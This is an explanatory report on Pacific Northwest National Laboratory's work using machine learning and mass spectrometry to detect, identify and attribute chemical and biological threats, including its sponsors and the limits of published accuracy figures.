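# Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AI work on chemical and biological threats

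## The laboratory, its sponsors and the limits of threat lists

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is a US government research laboratory in Richland, Washington. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns it, and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, runs it under contract. It dates from 1965, when its main job was to support the Hanford Site, a nearby complex that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Its scientists now also work on chemistry, biology, the electric grid and security problems. The security work covers chemical and biological threats such as warfare agents, toxins, dangerous microbes and illicit drugs, including fentanyl. The scientists develop ways to detect these threats, identify them and trace their origin. Some of this work uses machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

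PNNL's Laboratory Agenda (2025) reports $1.64 billion of spending in 2024, 6,437 staff and work for more than 50 agencies. PNNL's website gives slightly different figures for fiscal year 2024, $1.66 billion and 6,043 staff, perhaps because the counts come from different dates. The National Security Directorate, one of four research directorates, has about 1,600 staff and an annual budget of more than $800 million, according to PNNL's advertisement for its new head. That budget is roughly half of the laboratory's spending, if the figures cover similar years. Deborah Gracio, who used to run the directorate, became director of the laboratory on 1 October 2025 (Battelle, *Deborah Gracio Selected to Lead Pacific Northwest National Laboratory*).

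Most of the chemical and biological security work sits in the directorate's Nuclear, Chemical, and Biological Technologies Division. According to PNNL, the division's Pathogen Biology and Biochemistry group studies how pathogens and their hosts interact, and its CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) Forensics group works on detecting and tracing materials. Another group, Radio and Analytical Chemistry, supplies much of the chemistry, while a testing group evaluates complex detection systems. Data scientists and software engineers have a separate division, AI and Data Analytics. Several of the chemists who work on identifying unknown molecules are outside the security directorate, in Earth and Biological Sciences. Since 2024 PNNL has been a member of TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a US government taskforce that tests AI models.

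### Signatures

These groups share the term "signature", which PNNL uses for "unique or distinguishing measurements, patterns, or collections of data" in chemicals and biological molecules that matter to national security. A signature can be used to answer several different questions, which people often confuse.

Suppose a driver finds a puddle under a parked car. Detection is noticing that the concrete is wet when it was dry yesterday. Identification is working out from the green colour and sweet smell that the liquid is engine coolant. Characterisation is finding out what the liquid can do and how much there is. Coolant can poison a dog that laps it up, and a car that has lost two litres may overheat. Attribution is tracing the puddle to a split hose on this car and ruling out the van that stood in the same spot overnight.

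A signature that works for one of these tasks may be useless for another. Colour and smell are enough to identify the coolant, but they cannot show whether it came from the car or the van if both owners bought the same brand. To find out, the driver would need an impurity found in only one of the engines. PNNL's forensic chemists look for similar clues. John Cort, for example, uses nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures how atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field, to search for chemical patterns that could help authorities trace a chemical weapon to its source.

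The tasks also need not come in order. A neighbour who has never heard of coolant can see that the dog drank from the puddle and fell ill, and so can characterise the substance without identifying it. This matters because identification is the task that depends most on somebody having met the substance before.

### Lists and libraries

Biodefence agencies organise much of their effort around lists of known agents. PNNL gives anthrax, smallpox, Ebola and the original SARS virus as examples. These lists determine which agents a government regulates and which it stockpiles treatments for. They also shape the tests that laboratories build, since a typical test targets one named organism or toxin.

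Working from lists makes sense because money and laboratory time are limited, and a developer can check a test for anthrax against actual anthrax. Karen Taylor, the epidemiologist who leads PNNL's biodefence strategy, accepts that lists help to organise and prioritise work. But in PNNL's *Rethinking the Defense Against Unknown Biothreats* (2022), she objects that "lists limit the way we think about tackling the problem of unknown threats". Nature produces organisms that nobody predicted, and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, could produce ones that nature never has. Taylor and four co-authors therefore proposed looking for bioagent-agnostic signatures, patterns in the host's response that show harm whether or not anyone knows the agent. One of the four, George Korch, directed a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) biodefence laboratory, so the criticism of lists came partly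 from inside the government that uses them. At workshops with National Defense University, PNNL discussed the idea as an addition to the existing system, which seems sensible because working tests for known agents are still useful.

Chemists have a similar problem with reference libraries, which store measurements of known substances. To identify an unknown molecule, a chemist measures it and searches the library for a match. The measurement might come from mass spectrometry, which turns molecules into ions and measures their mass-to-charge ratio. A match on one property is weak evidence, because different molecules can have the same mass. Nuñez, Colby and colleagues (2018) describe the accepted standard in metabolomics, the study of small molecules in living things, as comparing at least two independent properties of the unknown with those of a pure, authentic sample. Someone must therefore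 have obtained or made the substance first. If nobody has, the search may return nothing, or it may return the closest entry in the library, which is worse if the user accepts it as the correct identification.

PNNL's *m/q Initiative*, which outlines its research programme on identifying molecules without reference samples, says that "up to 50-90%" of the constituents of a sample stay unidentified. The range is wide and oddly worded, and PNNL was making the case for a research programme. The figure also covers mass spectrometry in general, where most of the unidentified molecules are presumably harmless. But even the low end is a problem for security work, because an unidentified toxic molecule does not stand out when half of an ordinary sample is unidentified.

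Libraries fall behind, for example, when drug makers slightly alter the fentanyl molecule. Each altered version, called an analog, has its own measurements, which the people who maintain the libraries then have to add. PNNL develops detection methods and chemical standards for emerging threats, including fentanyl analogs.

Military sponsors have moved towards wider searches too. Bunja (2026), in *The Shield and The Spear*, reported that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a defence department agency that funds chemical and biological defence research, is evaluating untargeted sequencing in field exercises. The equipment reads genetic material from every organism in a sample, whereas a conventional test looks for one. But interpreting the results still depends on stored knowledge. SPADES, the software Bunja gives as an example, identifies unknowns with machine learning and "a curated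 database of unique signatures". Untargeted sequencing can therefore capture evidence of a new organism, but this does not ensure that the organism will be recognised.

### What machine learning adds

PNNL uses machine learning at several points in its work, and the simplest use is classification, which assigns an input to one of a set of categories. DTRA's *Finding Data in the Drift* (2024) explains how this works for images. People first label a set of training images with the correct category. A convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, assigns weights to features or groups of pixels, and training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the labels. Given a new image, the model calculates a probability for each category and picks the most probable one.

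The categories in that last step are again a list, chosen by the developers, and in the usual design their probabilities add up to one. A model trained on ten substances and given an eleventh will therefore spread its probability over the original ten and assign the sample to one of them, sometimes with high confidence. Engineers can add a rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, but they have to choose a threshold, and a strict one will reject real matches. Classification makes recognition faster and can handle messier data than a person could, but by itself it does not solve the problem of the unknown agent.

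Property prediction comes closer to doing so. A model is trained on molecules with known structures and measured properties, and learns how the two are related. It can then estimate the properties of a molecule that nobody has measured, such as its collision cross section, a measure of an ion's effective size and shape. With enough of these estimates, a chemist can search a library of computed entries alongside the measured ones. How well this works depends on how large the errors are. If two candidate molecules differ by 1% in some property and the model is typically wrong by 3%, the chemist cannot use that property to tell them apart and needs others. The m/q Initiative combines predictions of this kind with physical modelling of how ions behave in the instrument.

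Text is plentiful, but analysts have limited attention to give it. Software can score news reports by how likely they are to concern an outbreak or a chemical release, so that an analyst can read the likeliest ones first, though a person still judges what each report means. PNNL built a tool called Biofeeds to help analysts get through the daily volume of articles, which PNNL (2020) put at tens of thousands.

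The main obstacle for the physical measurements is scarce data. Few laboratories are allowed to handle the most dangerous agents, each experiment is slow and expensive, and real releases are rare and seldom happen near good instruments. Governments also have reasons to keep results secret. There may be only a few dozen labelled examples, or none, to train a model that needs thousands.

Researchers have several ways to work with limited training data. PNNL's plume classifier for DTRA used photographs of volcanic plumes as stand-ins for clouds of chemical agent. *Chemical signature characterization with hyperspectral imagery* (Byler, Forland and McKay, 2024) used physics-based data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering real ones. PNNL also lists few-shot learning, which aims to learn from a handful of examples per category, among its research strengths. All of these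 methods leave a question about testing, because developers who lack real examples for training usually lack them for checking the result too. High accuracy on volcanic plumes does not show that a classifier will be accurate on chemical agents.

Automated laboratories could help by producing more measurements. David Wunschel, a PNNL chemist, discussed them on a 2026 panel at the 14th Annual Joint CBRN Symposium, a meeting on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence. According to PNNL's *Symposium Highlights AI-Driven Advances Reshaping Threat Readiness* (2026), Wunschel pointed to the Genesis Mission, DOE's AI programme for science, and to PNNL's own investments in laboratories where AI helps to design and control workflows, data outputs and analysis. Wunschel said AI and autonomy have a role in "accelerating the pace of data gathering, harmonization, integration, and prediction".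 Harmonisation here would mean making data from different instruments comparable, which is probably as useful as any new model. Wunschel also saw uses in field sensing, threat characterisation and countermeasures.

These statements described goals, and PNNL's account of the panel contains no test results. Some of the equipment exists. PNNL reported in 2025 that it had launched new autonomous laboratories, and it planned to start construction in 2026 on an automated facility for measuring the traits of microbes. PNNL presented both as general science. It is unclear whether either will produce data on threat agents, which need special containment.

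### Who pays

PNNL lists DHS, the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health among its sponsors, along with its owner, DOE. According to a PNNL page archived in 2016, the Homeland Security Act of 2002 gives any part of DHS special access to the national laboratories. PNNL can also start projects with its own research funds and then show the results to agencies that might take them further. It did so at a DHS summit in June 2023, where its staff presented the m/q Initiative and a test meant to predict how dangerous a respiratory pathogen is. In PNNL's *Workshops Convene on Complex Homeland Security Challenges* (2023), the laboratory's director of homeland security programmes called the summit a chance to share "internal investments and laboratory-directed research initiatives".

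In *The Science of Connecting*, a 2025 essay in HSToday, PNNL staff name the DHS Science and Technology Directorate as a sponsor. *Defending against Biological Threats*, a PNNL fact sheet from February 2021, identifies the agencies that the laboratory's biological work serves.

| Sponsor | Part in the work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DHS Science and Technology Directorate | Sponsors homeland security research at PNNL | HSToday, 2025 |
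| DHS National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC) | Supported the development of Biofeeds | PNNL, 2020 |
| DTRA's Joint Science and Technology Office | Partnered with PNNL on the plume classifier | DTRA, 2024 |
| Department of Energy | Owns the laboratory; funds basic research on microbes and plants | PNNL, 2021 |
| PNNL's own research funds | Pay for work the laboratory chooses, including the m/q Initiative | PNNL, 2023 |

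The table does not list funding amounts because neither PNNL nor the sponsors give them in the accounts cited. It also leaves out Friend or Foe, a project mentioned in the 2021 fact sheet. For that project, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, paid PNNL to develop tests that tell harmful bacteria from beneficial ones.

Some of these arrangements, especially those with DHS, may already be out of date. Coyle's May blog post, *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), reported that DHS had closed its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office and spread the office's functions, staff and funding across the department. Coyle does not mention NBIC, which had been part of that office. On 30 July, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), which still described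 NBIC as responsible for integrating federal health surveillance information. DHS also asked suppliers about new tools around May 2026, according to FedScoop's *DHS seeks information on AI-powered biosurveillance*, which placed biosurveillance under the Science and Technology Directorate. DHS therefore still has a biosurveillance function, but it is unclear who in the department would now decide whether to keep paying for Biofeeds.

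DOE's support is uncertain as well. In *PNNL faces deeper workforce cuts under proposed federal budget*, Beaver (2026) reported that PNNL shed an estimated 400 jobs in 2025 and that the administration's proposed budget for fiscal year 2027 would cut deeper. Funding for nuclear nonproliferation work would rise, but some of the largest cuts would fall on biological and environmental research, the DOE programme that funds much of PNNL's basic work on microbes. Threat detection could therefore lose some of the science it draws on even if it keeps its own sponsors.

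Some sponsored work may never become public. The National Security Directorate includes foreign intelligence analysis, and its head is also the laboratory's senior intelligence executive. In the 2021 fact sheet, PNNL says its biodefence research helps to "address technical intelligence questions", without saying which ones. The laboratory and the agencies that pay it therefore choose which papers, press releases and contract notices outsiders can read. If no field trial of a method appears in these documents, nobody may have run one, or the sponsor may not have released the results.

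## Identifying chemicals that are in no reference library

PNNL's chemists have published fairly detailed methods for identifying unknown molecules, along with the results of a blind test. They compute what an instrument should record for each candidate molecule and compare that with what the instrument actually recorded, so they don't have to measure a pure sample of each candidate. They call this reference-free identification, although they still need known substances to calibrate their instruments and a list of candidates.

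### From a sample to a ranked list

A mass spectrometer can only steer molecules that carry an electric charge, so the chemist starts by ionising the sample. In electrospray, a common method, a charged needle sprays the dissolved sample into the instrument. A small molecule typically gains a proton, loses one or picks up a sodium ion. Each form has its own mass and shape, so the chemist has to compute each one separately.

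The spectrometer then measures m/z, often to within a few parts per million. This narrows down which atoms the molecule contains but reveals little about their arrangement. Isomers, which consist of the same atoms in different arrangements, have the same mass. Ion mobility spectrometry can often separate them. An electric field pushes the ions through a gas such as nitrogen, where bulky ions hit the gas more often and arrive later than compact ones. The arrival time gives the collision cross section, in square ångströms (Å²). Finally, the instrument breaks the ions by colliding them with gas, and the m/z values of the fragments give clues about which atoms were connected.

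A computer predicts the same properties for every candidate. To compare a measured cross section with a predicted one, the chemist calculates the relative error:

relative error = 100% × |measured − predicted| ÷ predicted

Nuñez and colleagues calculated errors as a percentage of the predicted value and accepted errors of up to 5%. Dividing by the measured value instead makes little difference when the error is a few per cent.

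In this invented example, an unknown ion has an m/z of 300.150, a cross section of 174.0 Å² and strong fragments at m/z 120 and 163. A chemist has four candidates, all with the right mass.

| Candidate | Predicted cross section (Å²) | Relative error | Predicted main fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 168.0 | 3.6% | 134, 149 |
| B | 175.0 | 0.6% | 120, 149 |
| C | 176.0 | 1.1% | 120, 163 |
| D | 190.0 | 8.4% | 120, 163 |

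The cross section rules out D, although its fragments fit. B has the closest cross section, but its lead over C is well within a typical prediction error of 3%. The fragments rule out A and B, which leaves C. The chemist still cannot be sure, because an isomer not on the list might fit just as well.

Real samples are messier, so Nuñez and colleagues wrote software that gives each candidate molecule points for each kind of agreement with the measurements. For example, a candidate earned three points for a closely matching cross section and three for a matching isotope pattern, the set of slightly heavier copies that accompanies each ion. The software reported a molecule as present if it scored at least six. The team chose the point values and the threshold by expert judgement before the blind test.

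### Computing a cross section from physics

The m/q Initiative works on both the measurements and the predictions being compared. PNNL's *Chemists Are on the Hunt for the Other 99 Percent* (2023) describes how Adam Hollerbach and colleagues joined two measuring instruments. One is an Orbitrap, a commercial high-resolution mass spectrometer. The other is SLIM (structures for lossless ion manipulations), an ion mobility device invented at PNNL that sends ions along a winding 42-foot track in a unit the size of a laptop. Ions came out of SLIM faster than the Orbitrap could process them, so Hollerbach added gates that discard some. The combined instrument measures mass, cross section and fragments in one experiment.

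For the predictions, PNNL lists HP-Ω, a program that calculates cross sections from simulated collisions, and QC-GN2oMS2, a neural network that predicts fragments from a molecule's atoms and bonds. The list gives no error figures for either. PNNL has published more about an older program, the in silico chemical library engine (ISiCLE). In *ISiCLE*, Colby, Thomas and colleagues (2018) tested the program against 1,983 measured cross sections.

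ISiCLE starts from a line of text that encodes a molecule's structure. It builds a three-dimensional model and adds or removes a charge at the most likely atom. Because molecules flex, the program simulates ten cycles of heating and cooling and keeps three shapes from each. Quantum-chemical calculations refine these 30 shapes, and another simulation bounces gas molecules off each one to find its cross section. The program then averages the cross sections, weighting each in proportion to e^(−E/kT), where E is the shape's energy, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so the low-energy shapes that the molecule adopts most often count the most.

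The average error was 3.2%. Colby and colleagues had adjusted their results with a straight-line fit to measured values, apparently the same ones they used for testing, so this figure could understate the error. But the error was almost the same, 3.1%, for compounds in separate test mixtures. The larger drawback is that one ion takes an average of 37 hours on one supercomputer node. A "Lite" version skips most of the simulation and runs more than 200 times faster, but its errors are larger.

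### DarkChem

Calculating cross sections for tens of millions of molecules is infeasible at 37 hours per ion. *Deep learning to generate in silico chemical property libraries and candidate molecules* (Colby, Nuñez and colleagues, 2019) describes a faster alternative, a neural network called DarkChem that predicts a cross section in milliseconds on a laptop.

DarkChem is a variational autoencoder, which has two main parts. An encoder turns a text description of a molecule into 128 numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the text from those numbers. During training, the software adds random noise to the numbers, which encourages the network to place similar molecules near each other. A small third part predicts m/z and cross section from the same 128 numbers. Training reduces the sum of three terms:

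loss = reconstruction error + noise penalty + property error

The noise penalty keeps the noise close to a standard bell curve. Without it, the network could shrink the noise to almost nothing and memorise its examples.

The team had measured cross sections for only 756 molecules, far too few to train such a network from scratch. They first trained DarkChem on about 53 million structures and their masses, which can be calculated from their formulas. They then trained it on about 609,000 molecules with cross sections computed by ISiCLE, a physics program, and finally on the measured cross sections. In this last stage they froze the autoencoder and adjusted only the part that predicts properties.

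| Method | Test | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| ISiCLE, standard | 1,983 measured values | 3.2% |
| ISiCLE, standard | Compounds in blind test mixtures | 3.1% |
| ISiCLE, Lite | Compounds in blind test mixtures | 5.4% |
| ISiCLE, most detailed | Eight isomers of one plant compound | 0.8% |
| DarkChem, final version | Held-out measured values | 3.0% |
| DarkChem, final version | 62 compounds in blind test mixtures | 2.6–2.8% |

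The DarkChem figures are less independent of the training data than they appear. Colby and colleagues repeatedly held back a tenth of the measured molecules for testing, but all of those molecules were also in the ISiCLE set, so the network had probably already trained on most of them with computed cross sections. It may also have trained on the compounds in the mixtures, since the ISiCLE set drew on a large database of toxic substances. A fairer test would use a family of molecules absent from all three training stages.

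The training data also excluded every molecule containing an element other than carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus or sulphur. This suits the study of metabolism, but sarin contains fluorine and mustard gas contains chlorine, so the published DarkChem cannot represent either. The team computed about 162 million cross sections but cautiously included in its library only the 91 million for molecules resembling the measured ones.

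DarkChem can also propose structures for an unknown chemical. The user starts from a molecule with the right mass and cross section, changes the 128 numbers that represent it in directions that keep both properties roughly constant, and decodes the results. Some of the decoded text describes no possible molecule. In one demonstration, the team generated a new relative of a known drug. Its predicted properties fitted closely, but nobody had measured its cross section. A generator like this is dual-use because it could also propose harmful molecules.

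Similar isomers are hard for both approaches. The eight isomers in the table had cross sections spread over more than 43 Å², yet an earlier machine-learning tool, MetCCS, was off by 6.4% on average because its inputs were nearly identical for all eight. ISiCLE's most detailed method was much more accurate but needed more computing. Many isomers differ by far less than these. SLIM instruments have separated compounds less than 0.01 Å² apart, while a 3% error on a cross section of 175 Å² is more than 5 Å². A chemist may therefore see two clean peaks but be unable to tell which molecule produced each one.

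### A blind test on mixtures

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave PNNL ten mixtures, each containing between 95 and 365 substances, without saying what was in them. Nuñez and colleagues searched the mixtures for 4,348 candidates, using ISiCLE's predictions and their scoring software. Mass alone could not distinguish about half of the candidates from their neighbours, so the cross sections were important.

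On average, 77% of the molecules the team reported were not among those the EPA had added, and the team missed 57% of the molecules that the EPA had added. Most candidates were absent from any given mixture, so even software that reported nothing would have scored well on overall accuracy, which was 91%. Counting only high-confidence identifications cut the false reports to 35% but raised the misses to 81%. An investigator who needs evidence against a suspect might accept that trade-off, but people checking a building for poison probably would not.

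Some of the reports counted as false may have been correct. The team found strong evidence for both the drug tamoxifen and a close relative, 4-hydroxytamoxifen, in a mixture to which the EPA had added only tamoxifen. The 4-hydroxytamoxifen could have formed in the mixture. Molecules also clump together during ionisation at high concentrations, which complicates the measurements. After learning what the mixtures contained, the team retuned its scoring and brought false reports down to 53% overall and 10% at high confidence, but it tested the new scoring on the same mixtures it had used for tuning.

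The test was also easier than a real search because every added substance came from a library that the EPA had supplied, so the correct answer was always on the list. PNNL needed no measured standards to search the library, but a chemist trying to identify a new street drug or a new agent can't be sure that the library includes it.

In a 2025 paper that PNNL lists among the m/q initiative's publications, Metz and colleagues proposed an "identification probability" that would let chemists assess confidence in an identification automatically and consistently across studies. For a security agency, knowing reliably which identifications are doubtful could be as useful as a lower average error.

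### Fentanyls and nitazenes

A PNNL team used DHS funding to add about 50 chemical structures to the libraries that police and hazardous-materials crews use, according to PNNL's *Complicating the Opioid Epidemic* (2022). But a PNNL chemist has calculated that billions of fentanyl analogs are possible, so Hollerbach's group looked for a trait that the analogs share.

In 2024 Hollerbach, Ibrahim and colleagues ran fentanyl, eight analogs and a similar molecule called W-15 through the SLIM-Orbitrap instrument (*Identification of Unique Fragmentation Patterns of Fentanyl Analog Protomers*). All nine fentanyls produced two separate ion mobility peaks, while W-15 produced one. This is probably because a proton can attach to a fentanyl molecule in either of two places, producing ions with the same mass but different shapes. The two forms also broke apart differently, which gave the chemists a second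 clue for recognizing fentanyls.

The same group then tested 14 nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids that can be more potent than fentanyl. Hollerbach, Lin and colleagues report in *Elucidating the Gas-Phase Behavior of Nitazene Analog Protomers* that all 14 produced two strong peaks. They also note that some antibiotics and the anaesthetic benzocaine have two peaks. Two peaks are therefore a reason to look closer, but a chemist still needs the mass and fragments to tell which family a drug belongs to. The fentanyl experiment included only one close look-alike, too few to estimate how often the method would mistake a harmless substance for a fentanyl.

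The chemists matched nine of the nitazenes to their exact structures, according to PNNL's *Researchers Develop High-Tech Methods to Stem the Flow of Fentanyl* (2024). The other five fell into two groups of very similar molecules, and the team could not tell which measurements belonged to which structure. Better predictions might distinguish such molecules, but only if their errors were far below 3%.

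Neither study's methods section describes any machine learning. The chemists processed the signals with ordinary software and interpreted the peaks and fragments themselves. They used purchased standards in clean solutions. The relative sizes of the two peaks changed with the amount of water, so a laboratory would have to control its sample preparation. Each analysis takes about an hour on largely custom-built equipment. PNNL suggests the approach for forensic toxicology laboratories and considers it too slow and expensive for emergency crews.

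Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another DOE laboratory, did use machine learning on this problem. In *Random forest models accurately classify synthetic opioids using high-dimensionality mass spectrometry datasets*, Arasteh, Magana-Zook and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on an answer, to classify whether a compound is a synthetic opioid from its fragments. The model used data from 245 opioids and 294 other chemicals and was 99.1% accurate on held-out compounds, or about one mistake in 106. A second model, trained on data from a more precise instrument, was 95.9% accurate. Arasteh and colleagues suspect that small differences in measured mass caused one fragment to be counted as several in that model.

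Both models also classified ten further compounds correctly, although a model with a true accuracy of 75% would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts. The non-opioids were mostly pesticides, pollutants and hydrocarbons, which resemble fentanyl less than many medicines do, so the models may have learned an easier distinction than the one between opioids and other medicines. All the samples were pure standards, whereas street drugs often contain a trace of opioid among many other ingredients. The better model did use data from a common type of instrument, which makes the method easier to use in the field than PNNL's. Livermore's method gives only the class of a compound, while PNNL's can sometimes identify the exact molecule, but the class may be enough for a police officer deciding whether to put on gloves.

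### Tracing a sample to its source

Once chemists know what a substance is, investigators may want to know who made it. As with the leaked coolant, the clues are impurities, whose pattern can vary with the raw materials, the equipment and even the location. Steven Ashby, then PNNL's director, called such patterns "chemical attribution signatures" in a 2017 column, *Detecting and Preventing the Use of Chemical Weapons*. He wrote that the signatures of cyanide, an industrial chemical with legitimate uses, were "probably unique enough" to reveal the factory that made it.

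Comparison is the hard part of linking a sample to a factory. Chemists need material from that factory, or at least a good idea of what its products contain, and they need to know how much its batches vary. They also need samples from other factories, because a match means little if many of those would match too. Reference-free methods can identify an unfamiliar impurity, but chemists still need these samples. Without them, a classifier could assign a product from a factory missing from its training data to one of the factories in that data.

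Ashby gave no error rates and did not mention machine learning. Error rates matter because a wrong attribution could lead a government to accuse the wrong state or a court to convict the wrong person. PNNL also helped form an international working group on chemical forensics, which could make it easier for laboratories to agree on how strong a match has to be.

### Plumes in photographs

The plume classifier that PNNL built for DTRA analyzes clouds photographed from a distance. Its volcanic training images came from public sources and include views from the ground, the air and space. DTRA says the results "preliminarily demonstrated a high efficacy" but gives no accuracy figure. The agency hopes to use the final model to estimate how much hazardous material is on a battlefield.

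Tests on volcanic images can show that a network handles irregular, drifting shapes against varied backgrounds. But volcanic plumes are usually huge and hot, and often full of ash, while a chemical release may be small and close to the ground. Many toxic vapours are also colourless, so an ordinary photograph might show nothing. Good results on some volcanoes may not even carry over to others. *GuidedSAM-Plume* (2026), a study of software that outlines volcanic plumes, cautions that small data sets may have inflated the reported performance of earlier networks designed to work across several volcanoes.

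Other developers have used closer substitutes. *PlumeNET* (Dupuis, Smith and Marinelli, 2019) trained a network on thermal images recorded at test events. The images showed simulant plumes, which are clouds of safer material that stand in for warfare agents. PNNL's classifier would need at least a test of that kind before anyone could say how well it recognises a chemical attack.

Measuring concentration is much harder than classifying a plume. The software would first have to mark which pixels belong to the plume and work out its size and distance. It would then have to convert brightness into an amount of material. For a gas that absorbs light, the basic relation is:

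absorbance = absorption strength × concentration × depth

In a photograph, a cloud 10 metres deep can look the same as one 20 metres deep at half the concentration, because the light a cloud blocks depends on its depth multiplied by its concentration. To calculate the concentration, an analyst needs to know the depth, perhaps from a second camera, and how strongly the chemical absorbs light. Absorption varies between chemicals, so the analyst would first need to identify the chemical by some other means. Sunlight, shadows and suspended droplets also complicate the calculation.

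## Recognising unknown pathogens and finding outbreaks

Biologists cannot work out how ill a new pathogen will make people as directly as chemists can compute some of an unknown molecule's properties from its structure. PNNL's biologists suggest measuring the pathogen's effects on the body, which could reveal the danger before anyone has identified the cause. This is still mostly a proposal. Government analysts have used Biofeeds, PNNL's tool for finding outbreaks, since about 2018. It searches news and official reports for signs that people, animals or plants are falling ill.

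### Asking whether an agent is harmful

Taylor and four co-authors argued for bioagent-agnostic signatures in *Beyond the List* (Leiser, Hobbs and colleagues, 2021). Even an unlisted pathogen has to attach to cells, enter them and survive the immune system, and the body tends to respond in similar ways. Unrelated pathogens should therefore leave overlapping traces in their hosts. If scientists can identify those traces, they can look for them in a patient with an unrecognised illness.

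Leiser and colleagues define a signature as a set of biomarkers, measurable in a clinic, that "accurately and reproducibly predicts the impacts of infection" without prior knowledge of the agent. Biomarkers are measurable signs of what is happening in the body, such as particular proteins or RNA molecules. A thermometer can show that a patient is ill, but a signature would also have to predict how severe the illness will become, so that doctors could decide whom to treat first while a laboratory identifies the pathogen.

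The supporting evidence comes mostly from known diseases. Many viruses trigger interferons, proteins that help nearby cells resist infection, and many bacteria compete with the body for iron. COVID-19 patients with disturbed iron levels fared worse than those with normal levels, and patterns in the blood of Ebola patients correlated with survival or severe disease. Host measurements can indicate severity within one disease, but recognising an unknown agent requires a pattern that holds across many diseases. The closest thing to a working example is a test that the US Food and Drug Administration had recently cleared, which uses the host's response to tell bacterial infections from viral ones. The test helps doctors decide whether to prescribe antibiotics, but it would not show how dangerous a new virus is.

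Leiser and colleagues favoured keeping the lists, partly because funders and regulators still have to tell researchers which pathogens to work on first. They expected adding signatures to take many years.

### From a sample to a prediction

*Computational and Systems Biology Advances to Enable Bioagent Agnostic Signatures* (Lin, Torres and colleagues, 2024) examines the data analysis this would require. Scientists have traditionally derived one signature from one kind of measurement. Lin and colleagues propose measuring the same sample in several ways, because a single result is often ambiguous. Inflammation, for example, can come from an infection, a cancer or an autoimmune disease.

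A laboratory would measure the host's response, perhaps by counting immune cells and recording which genes and proteins are active. Software would correct for differences between instruments and laboratories, then combine the results. Machine learning would search data from many infections for patterns that recur across agents but are absent in healthy people. The model would then use a sample from a new patient to estimate how harmful the agent is. PNNL still presents this as a vision on its website and invites research partners to help develop it.

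An experiment at the University of Texas at El Paso shows why combining the results is difficult. Five researchers each measured an identical sample three times with a flow cytometer, a machine that examines cells one by one. The measured percentage of CD4+ T cells, a common type of immune cell, varied widely between researchers and within one researcher's three readings, although all 15 readings should have been about the same. The experiment was small and involved no pathogen, but laboratories have used this measurement for decades, so newer measurements may well be less consistent.

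Suppose an infection lowers the share of these cells from 45% to 38%. If two people testing the same healthy sample can get 45% and 38%, a doctor can learn very little from a low reading. Statisticians call such differences batch effects when they come from who ran the test, the day it was run or the machine used. They can correct for some of these effects, but the work is slow and often needs human supervision.

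Differences between batches cannot be corrected if the batches coincide with the groups being compared. Lin and colleagues give the example of cancer samples sequenced at one facility and healthy samples at another. A model trained on them might learn to recognise the facility instead of the cancer. Researchers on dangerous pathogens could easily make the same mistake, because their infected samples are likely to come from a few high-containment laboratories, while healthy samples can come from any clinic.

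Old data could help if researchers knew exactly how others produced it. PRIDE, a public store of protein measurements, attaches descriptions to whole submissions rather than individual instrument runs, so someone reusing the data may not be able to tell which file belongs to which sample. Gene and protein databases also use different names for the same thing, and the translations between them are imprecise.

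Relying on reference libraries is also a problem when recognising unknown pathogens. Analysts usually match fragments of genetic material to known genomes and identify proteins by comparing measurements with predictions made from those genomes. Other software reconstructs genomes or proteins without a reference, but Lin and colleagues say these methods need lower error rates and work poorly on complex environmental samples.

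### Difficulties beyond the data

Healthy people differ from one another, and scientists know little about the normal range. Lin and colleagues found no public model of a healthy immune system as of 2023, because most stored samples come from people who were ill. False alarms become more likely as a test checks more biomarkers. If a test checks 20 independent biomarkers, each with a normal range that covers 95% of healthy people, about 64% of healthy people (1 − 0.95²⁰) will have at least one abnormal result. A model can reduce these false alarms by analysing the biomarkers together, but it first has to learn which combinations are normal in older people, pregnant women and people with allergies. Lin and colleagues recommend following healthy volunteers over time, which would be expensive but would also show how much one person varies from month to month.

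A shortage of pathogens to train on may be harder to fix. A study could include thousands of patients but only ten pathogens, and the number of pathogens matters most for predicting the effects of an eleventh. A fair test would be to train the model on nine pathogens, try it on the tenth, and repeat until each had been left out once. Even if the model recognised all ten, its failure rate on new pathogens could be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). That figure assumes that the new pathogens resemble the old ones, and an engineered one might not.

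The signal also arrives late, because a host has to be exposed before it can respond. This may be early enough for a hospital with several unexplained cases, but it would not help an official who wants to know whether the air in a station is safe. One way around this is to expose cells in a laboratory first. Lin and colleagues suggest an "immune system on a chip" that would react to foreign material in environmental samples. They also cite the tests from the Friend or Foe project, which identify harmful bacteria by how cells respond to them.

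PNNL has continued with tests of this kind. In July 2023, Zach Stromberg, a PNNL biomedical scientist, gave a webinar on functional assays, which test for what pathogens do, such as producing toxins or killing cells. According to PNNL, the talk covered a complete process for finding pathogens in real environmental samples, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. Results for the respiratory-pathogen test that PNNL presented to DHS in 2023 do not appear to be public either.

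Other groups were also still at the development stage. In *Harnessing Machine Learning for Agnostic Biodetection*, Sandholtz, Valdes and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed existing machine-learning platforms. They were optimistic because machine learning can find complex patterns across several kinds of data and has worked in healthcare and defence, but they treated effective agnostic detection in the environment as a goal not yet reached.

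In September 2026 DHS opened the *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge*, a contest with $999,990 in prizes for algorithms that detect known and unknown threats in environmental metagenomic data (genetic material from all the organisms in a sample). Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists in $1 Million* (2026) lists companies and university teams as finalists, but not PNNL. The finalists are now developing and demonstrating their algorithms, and DHS will choose up to three for the last stage.

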